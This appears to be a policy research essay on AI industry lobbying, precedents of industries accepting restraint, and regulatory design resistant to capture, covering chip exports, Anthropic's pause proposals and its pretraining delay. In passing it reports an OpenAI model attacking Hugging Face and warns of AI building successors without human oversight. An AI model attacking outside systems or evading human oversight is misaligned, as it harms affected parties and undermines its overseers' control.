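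Altman's 2023 proposal passes easily, although OpenAI later opposed much milder measures. A company gives up nothing by making promises before there is a bill, so its behaviour when a law might pass deserves more weight. Anthropic has a better record here than its draft suggests. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company annoyed the White House by lobbying Congress against the moratorium on state AI laws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it also disagreed with other large technology companies about a state bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

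The test cannot reveal motives, and a company may oppose a rule only because it is badly written. The test is most useful for comparing a company's successive proposals. Cimino has promised to change the draft's wording on state laws but has offered only further discussion of the power to block a model. Amodei says he will lobby on AI policy in person over the coming months, so legislators can ask him whether the Commerce Department should be able to suspend Anthropic's next model before a court has ruled.

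## Was lobbying decisive, or were other causes stronger?

Lobbying alone probably decided few of the AI cases. It seems to have affected what laws contained and when they took effect more than whether governments acted at all, and it worked largely by strengthening reasons officials already had. This fits research on lobbying over other issues, which finds a weak link between a lobby's money and its success.

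### Why influence is hard to prove

A lobby has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Suppose an AI law can be anywhere from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (a halt), and the legislature settles on 4. If it would have chosen 7 without any lobbying, the industry gained three points. If it would have chosen 4 anyway, the companies' lobbying may have had no effect. Or the companies may have pulled the law down by three points while safety advocates pushed it up by three, in which case both sides were powerful even though the law ended up where it would have been without any lobbying.

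Influence can also be hard to detect because policymakers anticipate a lobby's reaction before it acts. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of farm policy, where the European Commission probably considers how the farm lobby will react before proposing a reform, which leaves the lobby little to oppose. Deterrence by super PACs is hard to detect for the same reason.

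Researchers have several ways to look for influence, and people have already tried all of them on AI policy.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a decision through documents and interviews | How a request led to a result | Misses private contacts, so it tends to find too little influence | The committee record of why legislators weakened SB 53 |
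| Comparing the outcome with what each group wanted | Who got their way, even if the lobbying was secret | Mistakes coincidence for influence, so it tends to find too much | Comparing the EU's Digital Omnibus with companies' requests |
| Comparing similar cases | Whether results differ where lobbying differs | Other things usually differ too | SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Asking participants or experts | Who has a reputation for influence | Reputations can be wrong | The interviews by Wei and colleagues |

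Reputations for power can be very misleading. According to Dür, campaign groups and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complained about the other's power.

Comparing outcomes with preferences can understate the influence of lobbyists who ask for a lot. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole AI Act and got a delay to part of it. Measured by distance from its goal, Meta did badly, but a company that moves a law halfway towards an extreme demand may have had more influence than one that asked for what was going to happen anyway. Dür recommends combining methods, because process tracing and comparison with preferences tend to err in opposite directions.

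### Does money buy policy?

Most studies of lobbying begin with a famous fight, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to hearing tests for babies, and they followed each one for about four years.

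The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

Money may still matter. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and a rich lobby's campaign tended to draw rich opponents, so most fights were fairly even. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The richer side won six of the seven in which it defended existing policy, and policy changed in five of the 12 in which it wanted change.

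AI safety advocates roughly matched the industry's election spending in 2026, but companies and their trade groups account for about four-fifths of AI lobbying work. Advocates may therefore face a kind of imbalance that was rare in the study. Their choice of allies could also matter, since business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed unions but only nine of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups.

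The study's main limitation is that it explains failure better than success. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted to know more about what causes policy to change. The study also predates super PACs, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that today's policy may already reflect lobbying from decades ago.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what voters and interest groups wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 (described in The Journalist's Resource). They concluded that economic elites and business groups have "substantial independent impacts" on policy, while average citizens have little or none (quoted in Bashir, 2015).

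Critics pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it very hard to tell whose wishes counted. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

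The result for business groups comes from comparing policy outcomes with the groups' preferences, so it cannot rule out that officials agreed with business for their own reasons. But the data may understate business influence, because they cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, and pollsters are unlikely to ask about details such as the revenue threshold in a frontier safety law.

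The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because business can often be on the winning side even if the size of its budget doesn't explain why. Both studies found that most proposals for change fail, even popular ones. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time.

### The advantage of wanting nothing to change

Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues. Policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years, or on 58 after four. One failed proposal would have abolished a 3% tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for a war with Spain. Almost 100 groups supported the proposal, nobody organised against it, and it passed the House with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities, and the proposal died when the budget surplus disappeared.

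*You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, by the blogger cainhillier, cites research by the political scientist Christine Mahoney in which 81% of American lobbyists defending existing policy reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change.

Governments need a new law to restrain AI, so opponents can succeed just by delaying one. Delay helps them more in AI than in most fields because the technology keeps advancing in the meantime. Policy changed within four years on 40 of the 98 issues. Even if AI legislation passed within four years, it could arrive after companies had automated AI research, which Kokotajlo thinks is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2028.

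The advantage of the status quo explains some results that might otherwise look like signs of industry power or weakness. In December 2025 Congress left out of its annual defence bill both the preemption of state AI laws, which much of the industry wanted, and the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia opposed the act because it would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Both omissions preserved the status quo, although counting lobbying victories would give the industry one defeat and one win.

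The veto of SB 1047 also fits this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of industry power than it first appears. The European delay is stronger evidence, because the AI Act was already law and the companies needed to get it changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also became law against the usual odds, but only after legislators removed much of what the companies disliked.

### Causes that would exist without lobbyists

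Even if AI companies employed no lobbyists, governments would have reasons to hesitate to restrain AI. Officials in Washington most often cite the fear of losing to China. That fear explains broad decisions better than details. It might persuade a president to oppose a halt, but it hardly explains why California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine.

Governments also depend on AI investment for growth, which gives AI companies the kind of structural power that Charles Lindblom described. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and computing equipment. That is about 1.6% of American GDP. A compute cap that cut this spending by a fifth would remove $100 billion of investment. The effect on growth would be smaller, since some of the money buys imported chips or is spent in other countries,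 but few presidents would want to defend it to voters before an election.

The 2008 bank bailouts are good evidence that such dependence matters. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared how Britain and the United States treated their healthiest banks, which did not want government capital. HSBC could refuse it because most of its business was outside Britain. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase gave in because they depended on the American market and its regulators. Both countries had powerful bank lobbies, so lobbying does not easily explain the difference.

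This comparison is encouraging for advocates of restraint in the United States. Frontier developers rely on American customers, investors and data centres, so they may be more like Wells Fargo than HSBC. The American government could then have more leverage over them than it thinks, though a smaller country that developers could leave without much loss would have less.

Officials also have beliefs of their own. Governors Newsom and Polis both had doubts about strict AI rules, and those doubts went beyond any single lobbying campaign. About 40% of the main advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, many of whom worked with lobbyists on the same team. In the same study, the president's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but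 only 29% if it was. A large advantage in resources raised their chance from 76% to 94%.

People also disagree sincerely about how dangerous AI is. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm academic research and open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, so a critic could call her opposition self-interested, but many academics with no such investor agreed with her.

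New evidence of the danger seems to have changed some minds. Federal proposals became stricter in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos and an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. The leading AI companies sharply increased their lobbying over the same period. If money had been the main influence on Congress, the proposals should have become weaker, although some of that money came from Anthropic, which wanted stricter rules than its competitors.

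### How lobbying amplifies other causes

These explanations conflict less than they appear to, because lobbyists mostly work with people who already agree with them. cainhillier describes Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's theory that lobbying works as a subsidy. A legislator who already worries about China lacks time to draft amendments, find experts and count votes, so a company that does this work makes the legislator more effective without changing anyone's mind.

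The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time on their allies, which would be wasteful if their job were persuasion. It also suggests that a lobby may have little effect on what an official believes but a large effect on which of those beliefs the official acts on, and how soon.

It is therefore often pointless to ask what share of a decision lobbying caused. Suppose a governor will veto a bill only if he fears the state will lose jobs and prominent allies give him political cover. If he vetoes it after lobbyists recruit those allies, the fear and the lobbying were both decisive, because he would have signed the bill if either had been missing.

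### What would separate the explanations?

Decisions on which industry, security officials and voters want different things are more useful for judging who mattered, because the outcome is weak evidence of any one group's influence when all three want the same thing.

| If this were the main cause | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Fear of China | Governments restrict sales to China even when American companies object |
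| Dependence on investment | Companies win concessions without asking, above all where they could easily leave |
| Officials' beliefs | Policy changes when the officials do, whatever the companies spend |
| Disagreement about risk | Positions change after incidents and new research |
| Lobbying | Companies win even when security officials and the president want something else |

Controls on chip exports are the best test in AI policy of whether lobbying or fear of China has more influence. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, wants to sell them to China, while many security officials want to block the sales. A government driven by fear of China would likely regulate American developers lightly but strictly limit what China can buy.

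The record on chip exports is mixed. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and a year later the administration restricted those too, putting security ahead of a large company's profits. The Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025, but it reversed this in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

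Industry influence can explain both these chip sales to China and the same administration's resistance to regulating AI at home, which fear of China alone cannot, because Nvidia wanted the sales and developers wanted light rules. But the sales have other possible explanations. Some officials argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, and the administration also wanted a trade deal and a share of the revenue.

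The events of 2026 are more revealing. In July, legislators added the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, to the next defence bill. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's export provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve sales to China. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

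Sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) said that Trump approved curbs on the sales three times and that Lutnick stalled them. If they are right, neither fear of China nor Trump's own views can explain the delay, since both were reasons to impose curbs. That would make Nvidia's access to Lutnick a much more plausible explanation.

This still does not prove that lobbying was decisive. Lutnick may have believed in the sales himself or worried about trade talks. Investigators would need to know what he thought before he spoke to Nvidia, and whether he also stalled measures that no company opposed. They may soon learn more, because the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

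A scandal then drew wide attention to what had been a quiet dispute. Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and returned 11 days later. On 3 December he told the committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed export rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main question was how he had raised profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

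Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the scandal revived bills to increase congressional oversight, put location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass as high as 65%. Nvidia had at least as much money as it had in the summer, so public attention changed its prospects, as Culpepper's theory predicts. But the scandal was not the only cause, since the White House had already given Congress feedback on possible export controls in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

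Even if Congress passes new controls, Nvidia's lobbying may have paid off by delaying them. An extra $105 million in profit from sales during the delay would be ten times the campaign's $10.5 million cost.

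## When have industries stopped opposing restraint?

In the United States, makers of cars, petrol, cigarettes and ozone-destroying chemicals have all moved, at least in part, from fighting restraint to supporting it, usually because they expected to profit from the new rules or feared something worse. AI developers now have some of the same reasons to accept a slower pace, but much less reason to accept a halt, which would take away the growth their investors are paying for.

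### How DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these chemicals could destroy much of the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company first resisted limits and then helped bring about a worldwide ban.

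DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It asked Congress to wait for that research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But consumers turned against CFC spray cans, and in the late 1970s the United States banned most of them. European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They had too many factories for the remaining demand, so for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

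By then DuPont's scientists had found several replacements for CFCs, but each was either too toxic, or too expensive to compete while customers could still buy CFCs. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration showed little interest in further limits, and DuPont stopped funding the research on replacements.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. The company still resisted a full ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's critical case study. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel had found ozone loss far beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that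 it would phase out CFCs completely.

DuPont said it had based its March 1988 decision on science alone. The timing supports this, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the more important decision in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. DuPont expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred a treaty that would also bind its European competitors.

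It also expected to profit from the replacements, which would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs and which few competitors could make. Most customers could afford the change. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a chemical ten times as expensive would add $18, or 3%, to its price. But customers would not switch until governments restricted CFCs.

Profit cannot be the whole explanation, since the prospect of regulation made CFC replacements worth selling. DuPont had given up on them only a few years earlier, when little threatened CFCs. The company also overestimated its gains. Congress taxed producers' windfall profits and limited some of the replacements, and electronics companies found ways to make circuit boards without DuPont's chemicals.

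### Why carmakers accepted federal emission limits

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) argues that American carmakers accepted federal emission rules mainly to avoid state ones. California required emission controls on new cars starting with the 1966 model year. In 1965, with other states considering rules, the carmakers dropped their opposition to federal standards, and two years later they won federal preemption of state standards everywhere except California. They gave up little, because the first federal limits, for 1968 models, closely followed the California limits they were already building cars to meet.

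Public anger about smog may have made federal limits inevitable anyway, in which case the carmakers were only making the best of them. The carmakers supported only mild federal rules, which they wanted as protection from state regulation, but they couldn't keep the rules mild. In 1970 the Senate voted 73 to 0 for a law that demanded emissions cuts of about 90% within roughly five years, over the companies' objections. Elliott and his co-authors attribute that law to competition between President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger, for credit with environmentally minded voters.

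### How refiners divided over leaded petrol

The 1970 law also turned carmakers against leaded petrol. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. But lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet the new limits, so most cars from the 1975 model year onwards required unleaded petrol.

Refiners no longer had a common interest. Large ones invested in equipment that made good petrol without lead, while many small ones still depended on lead additives and had looser limits. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additives, sued to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from reducing lead in petrol, and lost in 1976. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, but instead tightened them and ended most of the small refiners' privileges.

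From then until 1987, a refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed could also sell the difference to another refiner. If one refiner could remove a gram of lead for one cent and another for four cents, the first could remove an extra ten million grams, sell the rights for two cents a gram, and make a profit of $100,000. The second would save $200,000.

Letting refiners trade lead rights made it easier for the EPA to move fast. Between 1985 and 1986 it cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1. It also let refiners bank unused rights from 1985 for later, which it expected to save them more than $200 million. But trading may have lowered refiners' costs without winning many of them over. The cars that could run on leaded petrol were disappearing anyway, and new studies of lead in people's blood had made the health case much harder to dispute.

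### Why Philip Morris backed tobacco regulation

Through the 1980s tobacco companies routinely denied that nicotine was addictive, because admitting it would have helped smokers who sued them. Then the companies began to lose in court. In 1998 Philip Morris and the three other major companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*.

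Philip Morris was preparing for federal regulation of tobacco years before it became law. In 1996 it started Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to repair its reputation. In 1999 tobacco companies were still fighting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in court over its authority to regulate them, but *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* shows from their own documents that they were also preparing for regulation. The companies won that case in 2000, so the FDA needed a new law. Congress passed one in June 2009 with Philip Morris's support. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and in August they sued over its limits on marketing.

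All three companies had signed the 1998 settlement and faced similar lawsuits, so fear of litigation cannot explain why only Philip Morris supported the law. It probably did so because it was the market leader, and limits on advertising make it harder for competitors to take customers from the leader. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris by preserving the status quo.

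The law gave the FDA power over ingredients and marketing, but the agency may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Cigarettes that were on the market by February 2007 don't need the agency's approval. Glantz and colleagues criticize health advocates for settling the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and not asking for more after the Democrats won in 2008. They contrast this with the ban on smoking on airline flights, which advocates won despite vehement opposition from the industry. Congress introduced that ban in stages from 1988.

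### What made the industries change?

The four histories suggest five conditions under which an industry may accept restraint.

| Condition | CFCs | Car emissions | Leaded petrol | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable substitute | Yes, more expensive chemicals | Yes, cars with emission controls | Yes for large refiners, which could sell unleaded petrol | No, but cigarettes stayed on sale |
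| A threat of something worse | Yes, stricter American rules | Yes, differing state rules | Partly, since the market for leaded petrol was shrinking | Yes, more lawsuits |
| A split within the industry | Yes, DuPont moved before European producers | Little | Yes, between large and small refiners | Yes, between Philip Morris and its rivals |
| Rules that bind rivals equally | Mostly, with extra time for developing countries | Yes | Mostly, once small refiners lost their looser limits | Formally, though the market leader gained most |
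| Compensation | None for DuPont | No | Indirectly, through trading | No |

Compensation seems to have mattered least, since no government paid the producers to accept restraint. The threat of something worse mattered more, and for DuPont it also created the market for a substitute. Governments therefore do not have to wait for an industry to find an attractive alternative on its own.

The table includes only industries that changed position, so it cannot show that these conditions are enough to cause a change. R.J. Reynolds faced most of the same pressures as Philip Morris but kept opposing restraint.

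### Can one AI developer slow down alone?

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. But it said a real pause would require agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. A pause by one company would merely "change who the front-runner is", Anthropic said in The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*.

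Employees of the leading companies made the same argument in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but one that slows down alone loses business and leaves most of the danger in place.

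DuPont's history supports the developers' argument. When only the United States restricted spray cans, American producers lost sales to European ones, and DuPont later made sure that the treaty gave its rivals no advantage. The argument is weaker for short delays, though. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, but the company remained one of the leading developers.

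Making a pause depend on China's agreement also lets a company support it safely if the company doesn't expect China to agree. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

A company's attitude to rules for its domestic competitors is a better test of sincerity, since those rules don't need a foreign government's consent. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement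 with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That does little to help a company that believes competition prevents it from slowing down, because its competitors can break their promises.

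### What did Anthropic's six-week delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

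Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the difference from Amodei's view is still very large.

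Both could be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor. But Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, so most of the progress toward dangerous capabilities continued too.

Anthropic's other new commitment may have more effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the shorter period using the AI Futures Project's model. The delay to superintelligence is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in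 September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

Anthropic has gone further than DuPont in one respect, because DuPont announced its phase-out only after governments had signed a treaty. But a delay this short is weak evidence of whether a developer would accept a long one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former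 OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### Do AI companies fear something worse?

AI developers have less to fear from the states than carmakers did in the 1960s, because the main state laws on frontier safety are similar. A stricter federal law is a bigger threat now that voters have shown their anger about data centres, and another serious incident could increase that threat.

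Lawsuits are less likely to have the effect on AI developers that they had on tobacco companies, which faced claims for illnesses that millions of smokers already had. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and after a large enough one, a developer could not pay for the damage. Lawsuits over smaller harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a child, may push companies towards safer products without giving them a reason to train less powerful models.

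Companies may also offer to support a law in exchange for protection from lawsuits and state regulation. Tobacco companies got such protection in 1965, when Congress required warning labels. The labels let them argue in court that smokers had known the risks, and the same law stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising. Amodei now rejects this sort of bargain, at least in principle. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should usually be free to go further than Congress. If Anthropic lobbies for a bill on those terms, it will be asking for less protection than either the carmakers or the tobacco companies received.

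The AI industry is also divided, which legislators could use. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that stand to gain from a rule and forming "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Anthropic could be such a company if customers and governments come to value safety more. But unlike DuPont, which had a specific product to sell once the old one was gone, Anthropic would have to sell much the same thing as before.

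### Why a halt is different

All four industries still had products to sell under restraint. DuPont sold new chemicals, carmakers sold cleaner cars, refiners sold unleaded petrol and tobacco companies sold cigarettes. AI developers could also keep selling their existing models during a halt, and because they would save the cost of training new ones, some might make more money in the short run.

Their investors would still lose a great deal, because most of the value of a fast-growing company lies in profits it has not made yet. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profits grow at a steady rate is

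value = next year's profit ÷ (return that investors require − growth rate).

Suppose a developer will make a $10 billion profit next year and its investors require a 10% return. If they expect profits to grow by 8% a year, the company is worth 10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.08) = $500 billion. If a halt ends that growth but leaves the $10 billion untouched, the company is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = $100 billion, a loss of four-fifths of its value. The real loss could be larger, since an old model soon becomes cheap to copy, or smaller, if companies find many new uses for it.

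Real developers depend on growth at least as much. Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf. CFCs, by comparison, were a billion-dollar-a-year product and one of many that DuPont sold. By the mid-1980s they were not very profitable.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are more like DuPont, because they have other large businesses that would survive a halt. That should make them more willing to accept one than OpenAI or Anthropic. They have not shown this willingness so far, perhaps because they have also invested heavily in data centres, which would earn less if models stopped improving.

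A halt to AI development would cause losses for people with pensions and savings as well as for technology companies, and a president who ordered one would have to answer to both. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and its shares make up a record one-third of Americans' wealth, according to Axios. By contrast, few voters owned anything whose value depended on CFCs when governments restricted them.

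Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the ozone treaty was a poor guide to climate change. A few producers expected to gain from the treaty, while its costs were spread across millions of customers. Limits on greenhouse gases would instead concentrate the costs and spread the benefits, and a halt to AI has the same problem. Slowing AI development would have it to a lesser degree, because developers would still get most of the growth they expect, but later.

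Tobacco may therefore be the most useful of the four precedents. Philip Morris supported regulation by an agency that could never ban its product. AI developers may similarly offer to accept testing, audits and even waiting periods as long as no official can stop them for long. Anthropic's October draft bill already resembled such an offer, since it would have let only a court block a model.

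## How can restraint be designed to resist industry pressure?

Rules on AI are harder to weaken if they take effect without a further decision, and if the people who check compliance do not depend on the companies they check. Governments have tried most safeguards against industry pressure when regulating banks, polluters or drug companies. Few have worked perfectly, and some can also protect the industry they are meant to restrain.

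### Acting before the industry grows

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, explains how waiting to find out what harm a new technology does before regulating it can go wrong. Officials learn about most harms only by watching people use the technology. As use spreads, they learn more, but the industry also grows and turns some of its wealth into political power. By the time officials know which rule would be best, companies may be strong enough to block it.

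Callander gives no figures, but some invented ones show the trade-off.

| Year of decision | Value of the best rule officials can write | Chance of passing it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| 1 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | 75 | 30% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 85 | 15% | about 13 |

Here the legislature should act in year 1, although officials still have a lot to learn. It might do better to create an agency in year 0, with the same 60% chance of success, and let the agency write the rule in year 2. This plan would be worth 0.6 × 75 = 45 if the industry never captured the agency. If a captured agency is worth nothing, the plan beats acting in year 1 only if the chance of capture is below one in three.

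Callander similarly recommends that Congress set up a new AI agency before any scandal, or at least decide which existing agency is in charge, so that companies cannot shop around for the friendliest one. Opponents would then usually need 60 votes in the Senate to take the agency's powers away.

He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with many workers and a popular message. Divided companies would lobby against one another, and officials would learn from their arguments. But the chapter also cites Callander and Li's finding that officials have more trouble getting companies to reveal possible harms when the market is more competitive. Breaking up the industry could therefore leave officials knowing less.

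Policymakers can also tighten rules after industry has held them off. Birhane and colleagues describe thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in thousands of children, as a turning point for drug regulation. American drug companies had been resisting a stricter law, which Congress passed in 1962 after the scandal. Federal AI proposals likewise became stricter in 2026 despite heavier lobbying. Callander's model is a good argument against waiting, but it does not show that late regulation must fail.

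### Rules that take effect automatically

A rule that applies automatically above some threshold is harder for companies to block than one that needs an official's decision, because they have to persuade someone to stop it rather than just benefit when an official does nothing.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, used both methods. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company's duties would depend on its computing power, revenue and spending on AI, so no official would have to choose which companies to regulate. But suspending a dangerous model would require a decision by the Secretary of Commerce. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding that the danger was still imminent.

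Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. Suppose the danger persists and the Secretary has a 90% chance of resisting the developer's pressure at each decision after the first. The chance that the suspension lasts all year is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

Congress can also write laws that restrict companies if a regulator fails to act. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. Such clauses, which lawyers call "hammers", give companies a reason to want the regulator to finish its work. In the EU, by contrast, unfinished standards gave companies an argument for postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

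Automatic rules are still vulnerable to lobbying, because legislators can change them before they take effect. For example, carmakers won several postponements of the emission cuts that Congress required in 1970.

Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can become outdated as algorithms improve. Ball put that improvement at around 400% a year in 2025. If the same capability needs a fifth as much computing power each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 4 × 10^24 in two years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

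A threshold based on what AI can do would last longer. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift staff and computing power towards serving customers or making AI safer. IFP thinks this could help people with different expectations compromise. A company that believes dangerous automation is far off has little to lose by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it arrives.

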